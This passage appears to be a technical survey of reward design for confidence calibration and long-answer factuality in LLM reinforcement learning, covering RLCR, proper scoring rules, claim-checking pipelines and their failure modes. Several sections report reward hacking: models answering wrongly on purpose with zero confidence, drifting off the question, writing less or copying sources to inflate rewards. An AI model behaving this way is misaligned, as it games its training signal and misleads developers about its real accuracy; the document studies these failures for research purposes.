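In general, the expected reward is $p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For an honest report, $q = p$, so the expected reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, the expected rewards for honest reports are 0.36 and 0.09.

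With the log score, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. If correctness still earns one point, a right answer with stated confidence $q$ earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. When the probability of being right is $p = 0.5$, an honest report earns $0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with $q = 0$ earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more until $p$ reaches about 0.65. A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes the problem, because the log score is unbounded. Damani and colleagues prove that some finite bonus is enough for any bounded proper score.

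They also built a small task to show the failure. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also output −1, which was always wrong. Under the log score, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model soon gave −1 with 0% confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. Under RLCR, the same model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and was still well calibrated.

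### RLCR as an average over abstention thresholds

The RLCR reward is closely related to the ternary rewards for abstention. Suppose a model states $q$ and the deployer's threshold is $t$. If $t$ is below $q$, the user gets the answer, which earns $y$ under the scheme $(1, t, 0)$. If $t$ is above $q$, the system abstains and earns $t$. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

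$$\int_0^q y\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = qy + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

Because $y$ is either 0 or 1, $y^2 = y$, and the RLCR reward $R$ simplifies to $2qy - q^2$. The average is therefore $(1+R)/2$, so RLCR in effect trains a model for a deployer whose threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The scale of the ternary scores matters here, as it did in RLEC. Averaging the scheme $(1, 0, -t/(1-t))$ evenly over thresholds up to $q$ gives a different reward from RLCR's, with $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The penalty for an error at 99% confidence is then about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. Recovering RLCR from these scores requires weighting each threshold in proportion to $1-t$.

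Tan, Lin and colleagues prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026) that any continuous, positive weighting with a finite total below each $q$ gives a reward under which a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly. A developer of a medical service could therefore put most of the weight on thresholds above 0.9.

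### What RLCR did in training

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty and without dividing advantages by the standard deviation. The model had to reason, answer, write a short analysis of possible errors, and then state its confidence $q$. One run used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the needed facts. Another run used 15,000 mathematics problems.

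They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. They also reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher $q$ than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). In each cell below, the first figure is for the training domain and the second is an average over five or six benchmarks from other domains.

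| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| None | 39.7 / 53.3 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 / 53.9 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus a classifier | 63.0 / 53.9 | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 / 56.2 | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| None | 56.1 / 47.8 | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
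| Correctness only | 72.9 / 52.5 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Correctness, plus a classifier | 72.9 / 52.5 | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7 / 50.9 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.60 |

Compared with the correctness-only model, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point in the training domain and greatly reduced the calibration error. However, the correctness-only model is a weak baseline because it never learned to report $q$. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, is a stronger baseline. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's clearest advantage is in other domains, and it needs only one model.

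Even there, an average error of 0.21 is too large for a deployer to trust a stated confidence of 90%. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

A model can also have low calibration error simply because its stated confidence matches its average accuracy. The correctness-only model stated between 85% and 100% confidence on almost every answer, which made it appear well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy happened to be about 90%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has no calibration error, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues got a similar result when they took the correctness-trained model and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence report. Calibration error on HotpotQA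 was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53.

The written analysis accounts for a small part of the improvement. Removing it raised the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding it to the correctness-only model lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis also cut the average RLCR response from 249 tokens to 113, which may be worth the higher calibration error for a low-cost service.

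### Confidence reward hacking

The log score did little harm when Damani and colleagues tried it on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% instead of 62.1%. Tan and colleagues found that it can do much more harm. In what they call confidence reward hacking, a model learns to give wrong answers with low confidence because this earns more reward than trying to answer correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after a separate training run on each dataset. Their modified HotpotQA removes two paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the evidence they need.

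| Reward | An honest attempt beats a wrong answer at $q=0$ if | Modified HotpotQA: easy / medium / hard | Original HotpotQA | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $p > 0$ | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 | 53.1 |
| Correctness and log score | $p > 0.65$ | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | $p > 0.5$ | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| RLCR | $p > 0$ | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
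| Even average of $(1, 0, -t/(1-t))$ | $p > 0$ | 61.1 / 40.0 / 19.2 | 64.4 | 33.1 |

The losses fit the theory well. With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. On the original HotpotQA, where the model is right about 65% of the time, neither hackable reward did much damage. This makes the problem hard to notice, since accuracy could rise in a run on mostly easy questions while the model gives up on the hard ones.

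Late in training, some of the hacking models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Such a reply misleads nobody, and the doubled Brier score is in effect an abstention reward with a threshold of 0.5. But the deployer can no longer choose the threshold, because lowering it can't recover an answer the model never gave.

Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards resist hacking. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one, both with continuous slopes. The reward is resistant if and only if it meets three conditions:

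- $f$ never falls as confidence rises, and $g$ never rises.
- At every $p$, $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$, so a small move away from the honest report gains nothing.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition matters because an honest report's expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. If that difference is negative at low confidence, the model earns more by making an answer that is probably wrong even less likely to be correct. RLCR barely meets the condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at $q = 0$, and any heavier Brier penalty would violate it. The log score meets the condition at all confidences above 1/203 if its weight is cut to about 0.19, and a training run with that weight kept its accuracy.

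Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee good training. The last reward in the table meets all three, but accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 20 points lower than with the correctness reward alone. This may be because it gives very little extra reward for attempting hard questions. At $p = 0.1$, an honest attempt gets about 0.005 more reward than a nonsense answer with $q = 0$, compared with 0.01 more under RLCR and 0.1 more under the correctness reward.

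### Supervised training on the confidence report

A developer who is satisfied with the model's answers and wants only better confidence reports can do without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then look at the probability $w_i$ that it gives to each percentage $i$ from 0 to 100 as its stated confidence. They fine-tune it to reduce

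$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This loss is the Brier score averaged over all the percentages the model could have stated. Its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to $p$. Each update uses all 101 percentages, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the ones the model sampled. The loss depends only on the stated confidence, so it creates no direct incentive to answer wrongly, but it also does nothing to improve the answers.

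Training with ConfTuner on HotpotQA reduced average calibration error over five datasets from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 0.38 to 0.29, and its error on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42. Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with prompting and two other training methods but not with RLCR. The closest evidence on that comparison comes from the RLCR experiments, where another supervised method, a classifier, did well in the training domain and worse outside it.

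### Confidence in the reasoning

RLCR scores the model's confidence $q$ in its answer, even if the model reached that answer by faulty steps. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model also state $r$, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. They subtract $\lambda_{\text{pos}}(q-r)^2$ from the RLCR reward when the answer is right and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}\,r^2$ when it is wrong. They trained on mathematics problems. The second figure in each cell below is again an average over benchmarks from other domains.

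| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9 / 47.6 | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8 / 46.0 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5 / 47.3 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6 / 47.2 | 0.32 / 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0 / 51.0 | 0.16 / 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1 / 51.6 | 0.15 / 0.17 |

RL-ARC is better than RLCR on every figure, though mostly by small margins. For Qwen2.5-7B in other domains, RL-ARC made stated confidence more accurate on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with either method, so a confidence threshold would be of little use there.

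The added terms also make the reward improper. If both weights equal $\lambda$, the expected reward is highest at

$$q = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}$$

which is below $p$ for any uncertain answer. With $\lambda = 1$, a model with a 50% chance of being right should state 40%. That could help an overconfident model simply by pushing its numbers down, but the ablation suggests another cause. Without the term for right answers, the best $q$ is $p$ again, and calibration error in other domains was 0.15, slightly lower than with both terms. In this version, the best $r$ is 0 for every uncertain answer, so $r$ has no value as an honest report. Training the model to lower $r$ after mistakes may still carry over to $q$.

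### Confidence in longer answers

A single percentage means little for a biography with thirty claims. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A separate model compares each sentence with evidence and gives it a factuality value $f$ between 0 and 1 (the next section explains such checks). With the stated score rescaled to $c$, the sentence earns a reward based on

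$$f \ln c + (1-f)\ln(1-c)$$

and the response earns the average over its sentences. After training with GRPO or on pairs of better and worse examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It were better calibrated than with earlier methods. The approach is also about 20 times faster than estimating confidence by sampling several answers and comparing them.

This is the log score without a point for correctness, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately do not penalize false sentences in this term. A false sentence with a confidence of 0.1 earns as much as a true one with 0.9. In principle, a model could earn a high reward by writing obvious falsehoods and marking them as such, and only the smaller rewards for informativeness and format discourage this. Training on pairs avoids the problem because both examples contain the same sentences and differ only in their scores. Partial credit also makes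 the scores ambiguous, since a 5 may mean that the sentence has an even chance of being true or that half of it is true.

Before RLCR, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging hedged prose by its effect on a reader. The model wrote a paragraph on the subject of a question with a known answer. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model's reward was the log of the probability on the true one. If the reader gives the right answer 60%, the reward is $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$. If the reader splits the probability evenly among four answers, including the right one, the reward is $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$.

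The log score is safe in this form because nonsense gives the reader no useful information, so the model gains nothing by being wrong on purpose. Band and colleagues first trained the model to hedge, so that reinforcement learning could strengthen those hedges. They sampled many paragraphs per question, had another model summarize them with hedges that matched how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned on the summaries. The resulting Llama 2 7B was much better calibrated than models trained for factuality alone, with similar accuracy. However, the definition depends on the reader, and a person may interpret "I am fairly sure" differently from the simulated reader used in training.

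### Whether a stated number changes what people believe

A deployer can apply a threshold to $q$ without showing $q$ to users. If the interface shows $q$ instead, how useful $q$ is depends on how people react to it.

People react at least somewhat to an AI's stated confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low, a small but statistically clear effect. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low confidence scores significantly reduced trust and agreement and made diagnosis take longer, while high scores raised trust only slightly.

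Wording has less predictable effects. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people in which a moderately confident tone moved participants toward the AI's position, but very definite language could make them less willing to change their minds. A model that turns $q = 0.99$ into an emphatic sentence might therefore persuade fewer people than one that sounds a little less sure.

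Calibration helps readers only if they find a 70% answer more convincing than a 60% one and less convincing than a 90% one. Comparisons of high and low confidence cannot establish this. People may also overreact to doubt. In the same experiment, low-confidence responses could push participants away from the AI's suggestion, which would be a mistake if the model gave its answer a 40% chance and every alternative was less likely.

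## Checking the claims of long answers against retrieved documents

Unlike the answer to a short factual question, a biography can't be graded against a single reference answer. To reward factuality in long responses, developers split each response into claims that can be checked individually, search for evidence on each claim, and combine the results into one score.

### From a paragraph to a reward

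Suppose a user asks about Ines Varga, an invented engineer, and the model writes:

> Ines Varga (born 1931) was a Hungarian bridge engineer. She studied in Budapest and designed the Tarna footbridge, which opened in 1968. Her colleagues admired her. She won the National Engineering Medal twice.

A language model called the extractor rewrites the paragraph as separate claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "She studied in Budapest" becomes "Ines Varga studied in Budapest". A search engine finds documents for each claim, and another language model, the verifier, labels the claim as supported or unsupported.

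| Claim | What the documents contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Varga was born in 1931 | An obituary with the same year | Supported |
| Varga was a Hungarian bridge engineer | The same description, in the obituary | Supported |
| Varga studied in Budapest | Nothing about her education | Unsupported |
| Varga designed the Tarna footbridge | A town history with her name as designer | Supported |
| The Tarna footbridge opened in 1968 | A newspaper report of its opening in 1971 | Unsupported |
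| Varga won the National Engineering Medal twice | A list of winners with her name once | Unsupported |

The extractor drops "Her colleagues admired her" because no document could confirm or refute it. The retrieved documents support three of the other six claims, so factual precision is 0.5. The unsupported claim about Budapest may be true, but it lowers precision as much as the wrong opening date does.

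The simplest reward is precision. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the other paragraphs about Varga have an average precision of 0.3, lower than this one's, the update makes this whole paragraph more probable, including the wrong date. Responses without such an error tend to score higher, so training does remove it, but only gradually.

### From measuring factuality to training for it

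Researchers first built this procedure to evaluate models. FActScore (2023) splits biographies into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects and uses Google Search. It also rewrites claims with vague references and discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and reads the neighbouring sentences for context, so it doesn't need the rewriting step. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) recounts that VeriScore's developers objected to SAFE's relevance check because it also removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore has no such check, so it gives credit for true statements that don't answer the question.

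Tian and colleagues used FActScore as a training signal in 2023. They scored several responses to each prompt, paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other one. The scoring can be slow because it happens before training starts.

FLAME (2024) applies the idea to general instructions. For fact-seeking prompts, it fine-tunes the model on the model's own responses instead of human ones, because training on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination. It then ranks preference pairs by factual precision. For Llama 2 70B, the published FActScore on biographies was 42.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and DPO and 47.9% with FLAME. FLAME's supervised stage alone reached 49.5%, so its preference stage did not raise this score.

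When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the whole procedure, FLAME was ahead by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. They also failed to reproduce the finding that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred its responses to the ordinary pipeline's in 37.7% of comparisons, compared with the published 51.2%. The cause of these differences is unclear because the researchers had to replace unreleased reward models and use a newer judge.

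### Why precision alone is a bad reward

A response with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, while a response with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.9. Training on precision would favour the shorter response, although the longer one contains six times as many supported claims.

The incentive applies to every further claim. Suppose a response has $F$ supported claims out of $T$, and the model could add one more that has a probability $p$ of being supported. Expected precision rises only if

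$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{F}{T}$$

Adding a claim raises a response's expected precision only if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the precision of the response so far. If all three claims so far are supported, adding an uncertain claim can't raise precision.

Amatya and colleagues measured an extreme case, a model trained on data with very short answers that replied to requests for biographies in about three words. Its precision of 0.374 was the highest of the six models they compared, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response. The untrained Llama model had a precision of 0.351 with 12 supported claims.

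A model can also raise precision by adding statements that are almost certainly true, rather than by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It called him an immigration attorney, said details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a different formula that keeps the threshold constant. It gives each correct claim $1-\epsilon$ and each wrong claim $-\epsilon$, then sums them. An omitted claim earns 0. These are the short-answer rewards $(1-t, 0, -t)$ with $t = \epsilon$, so including a claim raises the expected reward when $p > \epsilon$, regardless of the rest of the response. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the response with 18 of 20 claims correct earns 8 points and the one with 3 of 3 earns 1.5. But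 the sum has no upper limit, and a true claim about immigration law earns as much as one about Leon Wildes.

### Learning to Reason for Factuality

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues wanted to train them to be more factual, having found that they hallucinate more in long answers than non-reasoning models do. Across six benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

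Their reward has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\, w$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that it is defined when there are no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, $w$ is 1 if a language model judges the response better than a reference response from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. A response that breaks the required format gets a reward of −1. The main model used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so its reward had no separate term for detail.

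The table shows the reward for the two responses above and for a third with 30 true claims that do not answer the question. The values are for a case where the judge prefers only the detailed response to the reference.

| | Brief | Detailed | Off the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 3 of 3 | 18 of 20 | 30 of 30 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
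| Total with $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.750 | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Total with $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.889 | 1.252 | 1.311 |

The added 1 alone puts the detailed response ahead of the brief one. It changes the threshold for including a claim from $F/T$ to $F/(T+1)$, which matters mainly in short responses. Suppose a model has ten claims that are each 95% likely to be supported. Stating them all gives an average first term of 0.864, so adding a claim with an 80% chance of support lowers that term by about 0.005. A detail weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ would add about 0.007 for the same claim, so including it would slightly raise the total reward.

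The off-topic response still has the highest total. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so it can only change the order of responses whose totals without it differ by less than 0.1.

Online training also requires fast verification, because the model produces new responses at every step. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sent sentences and claims to the language models in batches, ran the web searches concurrently, and used 32 GPUs just for extraction and verification. This cut the average time to under five seconds.

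They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had Llama 4 write 7,000 fact-seeking prompts. For 3,000 of these, they sampled ten responses each and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. They used the other 4,000 for GRPO, with four responses per prompt and without dividing by the standard deviation. As an offline comparison, they trained a model with DPO on pairs of responses that differed in precision but were similar in length.

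The six benchmarks were LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, FactBench-Hard and Factory-Hard. Final scoring used the original VeriScore, with a different extractor and verifier from those used in training. GPT-4o judged helpfulness by comparing responses with the starting model's. The table gives averages, and the hallucination rate is 100% minus precision.

| Training | Hallucination rate (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
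|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 32.2 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online: precision term only | 30.3 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Online: precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 25.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online: precision and relevance (main model) | 31.9 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Online: all three terms ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 32.9 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
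| Online: all three terms ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 33.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The main model's hallucination rate was 23.1 points lower than the starting model's, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. It hallucinated about as often as the DPO model, so online training's advantage over DPO was in detail and helpfulness. Much of this advantage came from the reward, which included a relevance term, whereas the DPO pairs did not account for relevance. Without that term, online training had a win rate of only 43.5%. Adding it raised the win rate by 11 points, about two-thirds of the gap between DPO and the main model.

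The model in the row for precision and detail has the lowest hallucination rate in the table and 63% more supported claims than the starting model. Someone who looked only at those two columns would have chosen it, but it also has the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but less pertinent.

People did not check any of these results, and later tests by other groups are less favourable. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. A score combining precision with the number of supported claims rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell slightly for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B started at about the same score as Llama, so the starting score does not explain the difference. Researchers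 may put less effort into tuning a competing method than their own.

Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact prompts, while the number of supported claims fell. They trained for about a tenth of the original steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so their result is weak evidence against the original, though it suggests that a scaled-down version of the training achieves little.

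### A checklist instead of a search engine

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves retrieval to before training. In its method, KLCF, the base model writes eight responses to each training question. An extractor collects the claims, and a verifier checks them against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor points, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a truthfulness reward model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

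During reinforcement learning, a small verifier marks each checklist fact as consistent with the response, contradicted by it or missing from it. The factual reward, in the best-performing version, is

$$\tfrac14\,(\text{recall}) + \tfrac14\,(\text{checklist precision}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{average truthfulness score})$$

Recall is the share of all checklist facts that the response states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share, but counted only over the facts that the response either states correctly or contradicts. The total reward also includes smaller rewards for general quality, format and length.

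The next table uses the same three responses with an invented checklist of ten facts and invented truthfulness scores.

| | Brief | Detailed | Off the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent / contradicted / missing | 3 / 0 / 7 | 8 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Checklist precision | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Average truthfulness score | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Factual reward | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

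The off-topic response now ranks last, because true statements about other subjects match nothing on the checklist. Scoring against the checklist is a clear improvement on counting supported claims.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared rewards on a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. In the table, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The win rate is against the model before training with these rewards.

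| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.532 | – |
| FActScore | 0.472 | 0.647 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 | 79.3% |

Training on FActScore alone raised precision the most, but it lowered recall and sharply lowered the win rate under the judge. Adding a simple count of claims to the reward raised both recall and the win rate above the starting model's, so KLCF's advantage over that simple reward is modest.

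KLCF needs both parts of its reward. In runs that started from the base model, the truthfulness model alone raised LongWiki precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. The checklist alone slightly raised recall and slightly lowered precision.

Computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore with external search. A full training step, including its other work, was 5.4 times as fast. Preparing the checklists and reward models took about 20 hours, which the time saved makes up for after roughly 78 steps.

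The model can learn only from what its base version already expresses, because a fact that appears in none of the base model's eight responses cannot enter the checklist. Li, Wang and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to state what it knows, not learn new facts. KLCF could still help with a mistaken belief, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, as long as the base model sometimes gets it right. The check against Wikipedia would then refute the myth and add the correct statement to the checklist. If all eight responses repeat the myth, the reward model can still learn to give it a low score, but no correction reaches the checklist.

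Only the truthfulness model assesses claims that are not on the checklist. In a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14-billion-parameter version was right 83% of the time. A search engine could confirm a correct new claim that this model would reject.

### Where the labels go wrong

The choice of documents can change the results more than training does. Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographical claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The ranking of the trained models changed, and the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140 because Wikipedia supported fewer of its claims. A reward based on Wikipedia would therefore discourage many true statements about less famous people. A reward based on web search could instead encourage false statements, because a search can return an unreliable page or one about another person with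 the same name.

Other errors arise when the extractor separates a claim from its context. "It opened in 1968" can't be checked without the name of the bridge, and a wrong guess at the name leads the search to the wrong documents. In the evaluation by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore turned a list of song titles into claims and marked the bare titles as supported. It also counted "was a community leader" twice because one version had a grammatical mistake. When they ran the scoring twice on the same responses, fewer than half of the responses produced the same list of claims both times.

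To test the verifier, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. They agreed on only 78% of them, so the human labels are themselves uncertain. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones; the rest had support in the evidence. Rejecting supported claims makes precision look lower than it is, and in training it could teach a model to avoid true claims whose evidence is hard to interpret.

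Speeding up verification can add mistakes. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) trains a medical model with reinforcement learning, checking claims during training and storing the verdicts. When a new claim is similar to an old one, the system reuses the old verdict. The paper notes that the system may treat two claims as equivalent when they differ only in a drug's dosage, an error that can harm a patient.

Many claims can't be confirmed or refuted from the retrieved documents. When Li, Wang and colleagues checked about 693,000 claims from the 14-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia refuted about 26,000 and had too little information on about 115,000. They left the undecided claims out of the training data for the truthfulness model. VeriScore has no undecided category and labels claims without evidence as unsupported. Counting undecided claims as errors discourages a model from stating obscure truths, whereas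 ignoring them would let it make up details that nobody has documented.

### How models exploit the reward

When Amatya and colleagues trained with the same reward but without the relevance term, the model drifted off the question, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also seen in early experiments. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

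The reward has a serious flaw in that a model that lacks the facts earns far more by changing the subject than by abstaining. A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so its precision term is 0, the same as for a biography in which every claim is false. Either response could gain at most 0.1 from the relevance term.

It is less certain that this training made the model drift more. Amatya and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking because the reward rises with the number of irrelevant true claims. But 36% of the biographies from their run with the full reward contained such claims, compared with 36% to 46% for the models that answered at length. The average reward also hardly changed during training. The run shows what the reward would encourage, but the win rates in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* are better evidence that longer training increases drift.

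It is easier to demonstrate that a model says less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on two models. For each question, they wrote a rubric listing the points a good answer should include, then measured how much of it each response covered. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. "Fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentences.

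| Reward | Fully supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| Rubric only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

With support as the only reward, the model wrote less than half as many factual sentences and covered less than half as much of the rubric. Adding general reward terms for detail and relevance barely helped this model, although it did help the other model, Qwen3-4B. Using a rubric in the reward restored coverage, because a rubric specifies which facts a response should contain, and nearly twice as many answers were still fully supported as before training. The support term was all-or-nothing instead of a proportion, so this is not an exact test of the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

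A reward for coverage alone fails in the opposite way, as the last row shows. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Eat Your Precision*. On a medical benchmark, a model trained on rubric coverage won only 10.6% of comparisons with its starting model. Adding a precision term that requires each part of a response to be both necessary and correct raised the win rate to 68.0%, with shorter responses and similar coverage.

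Models that write from documents in the prompt have another shortcut, which is to copy them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the rates at which copied sentences and the model's own sentences have support, the reward is

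$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In a set of human-labelled responses, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the models' own sentences lacked support. At those rates, a model that goes from copying nothing to copying every sentence raises its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 without getting better at writing accurate sentences.

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, with and without two common defences. The figures come from ASQA, a set of questions that require long answers. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how often the answer contains the expected short answers.

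| Training | Reward | Text copied (%) | Words | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

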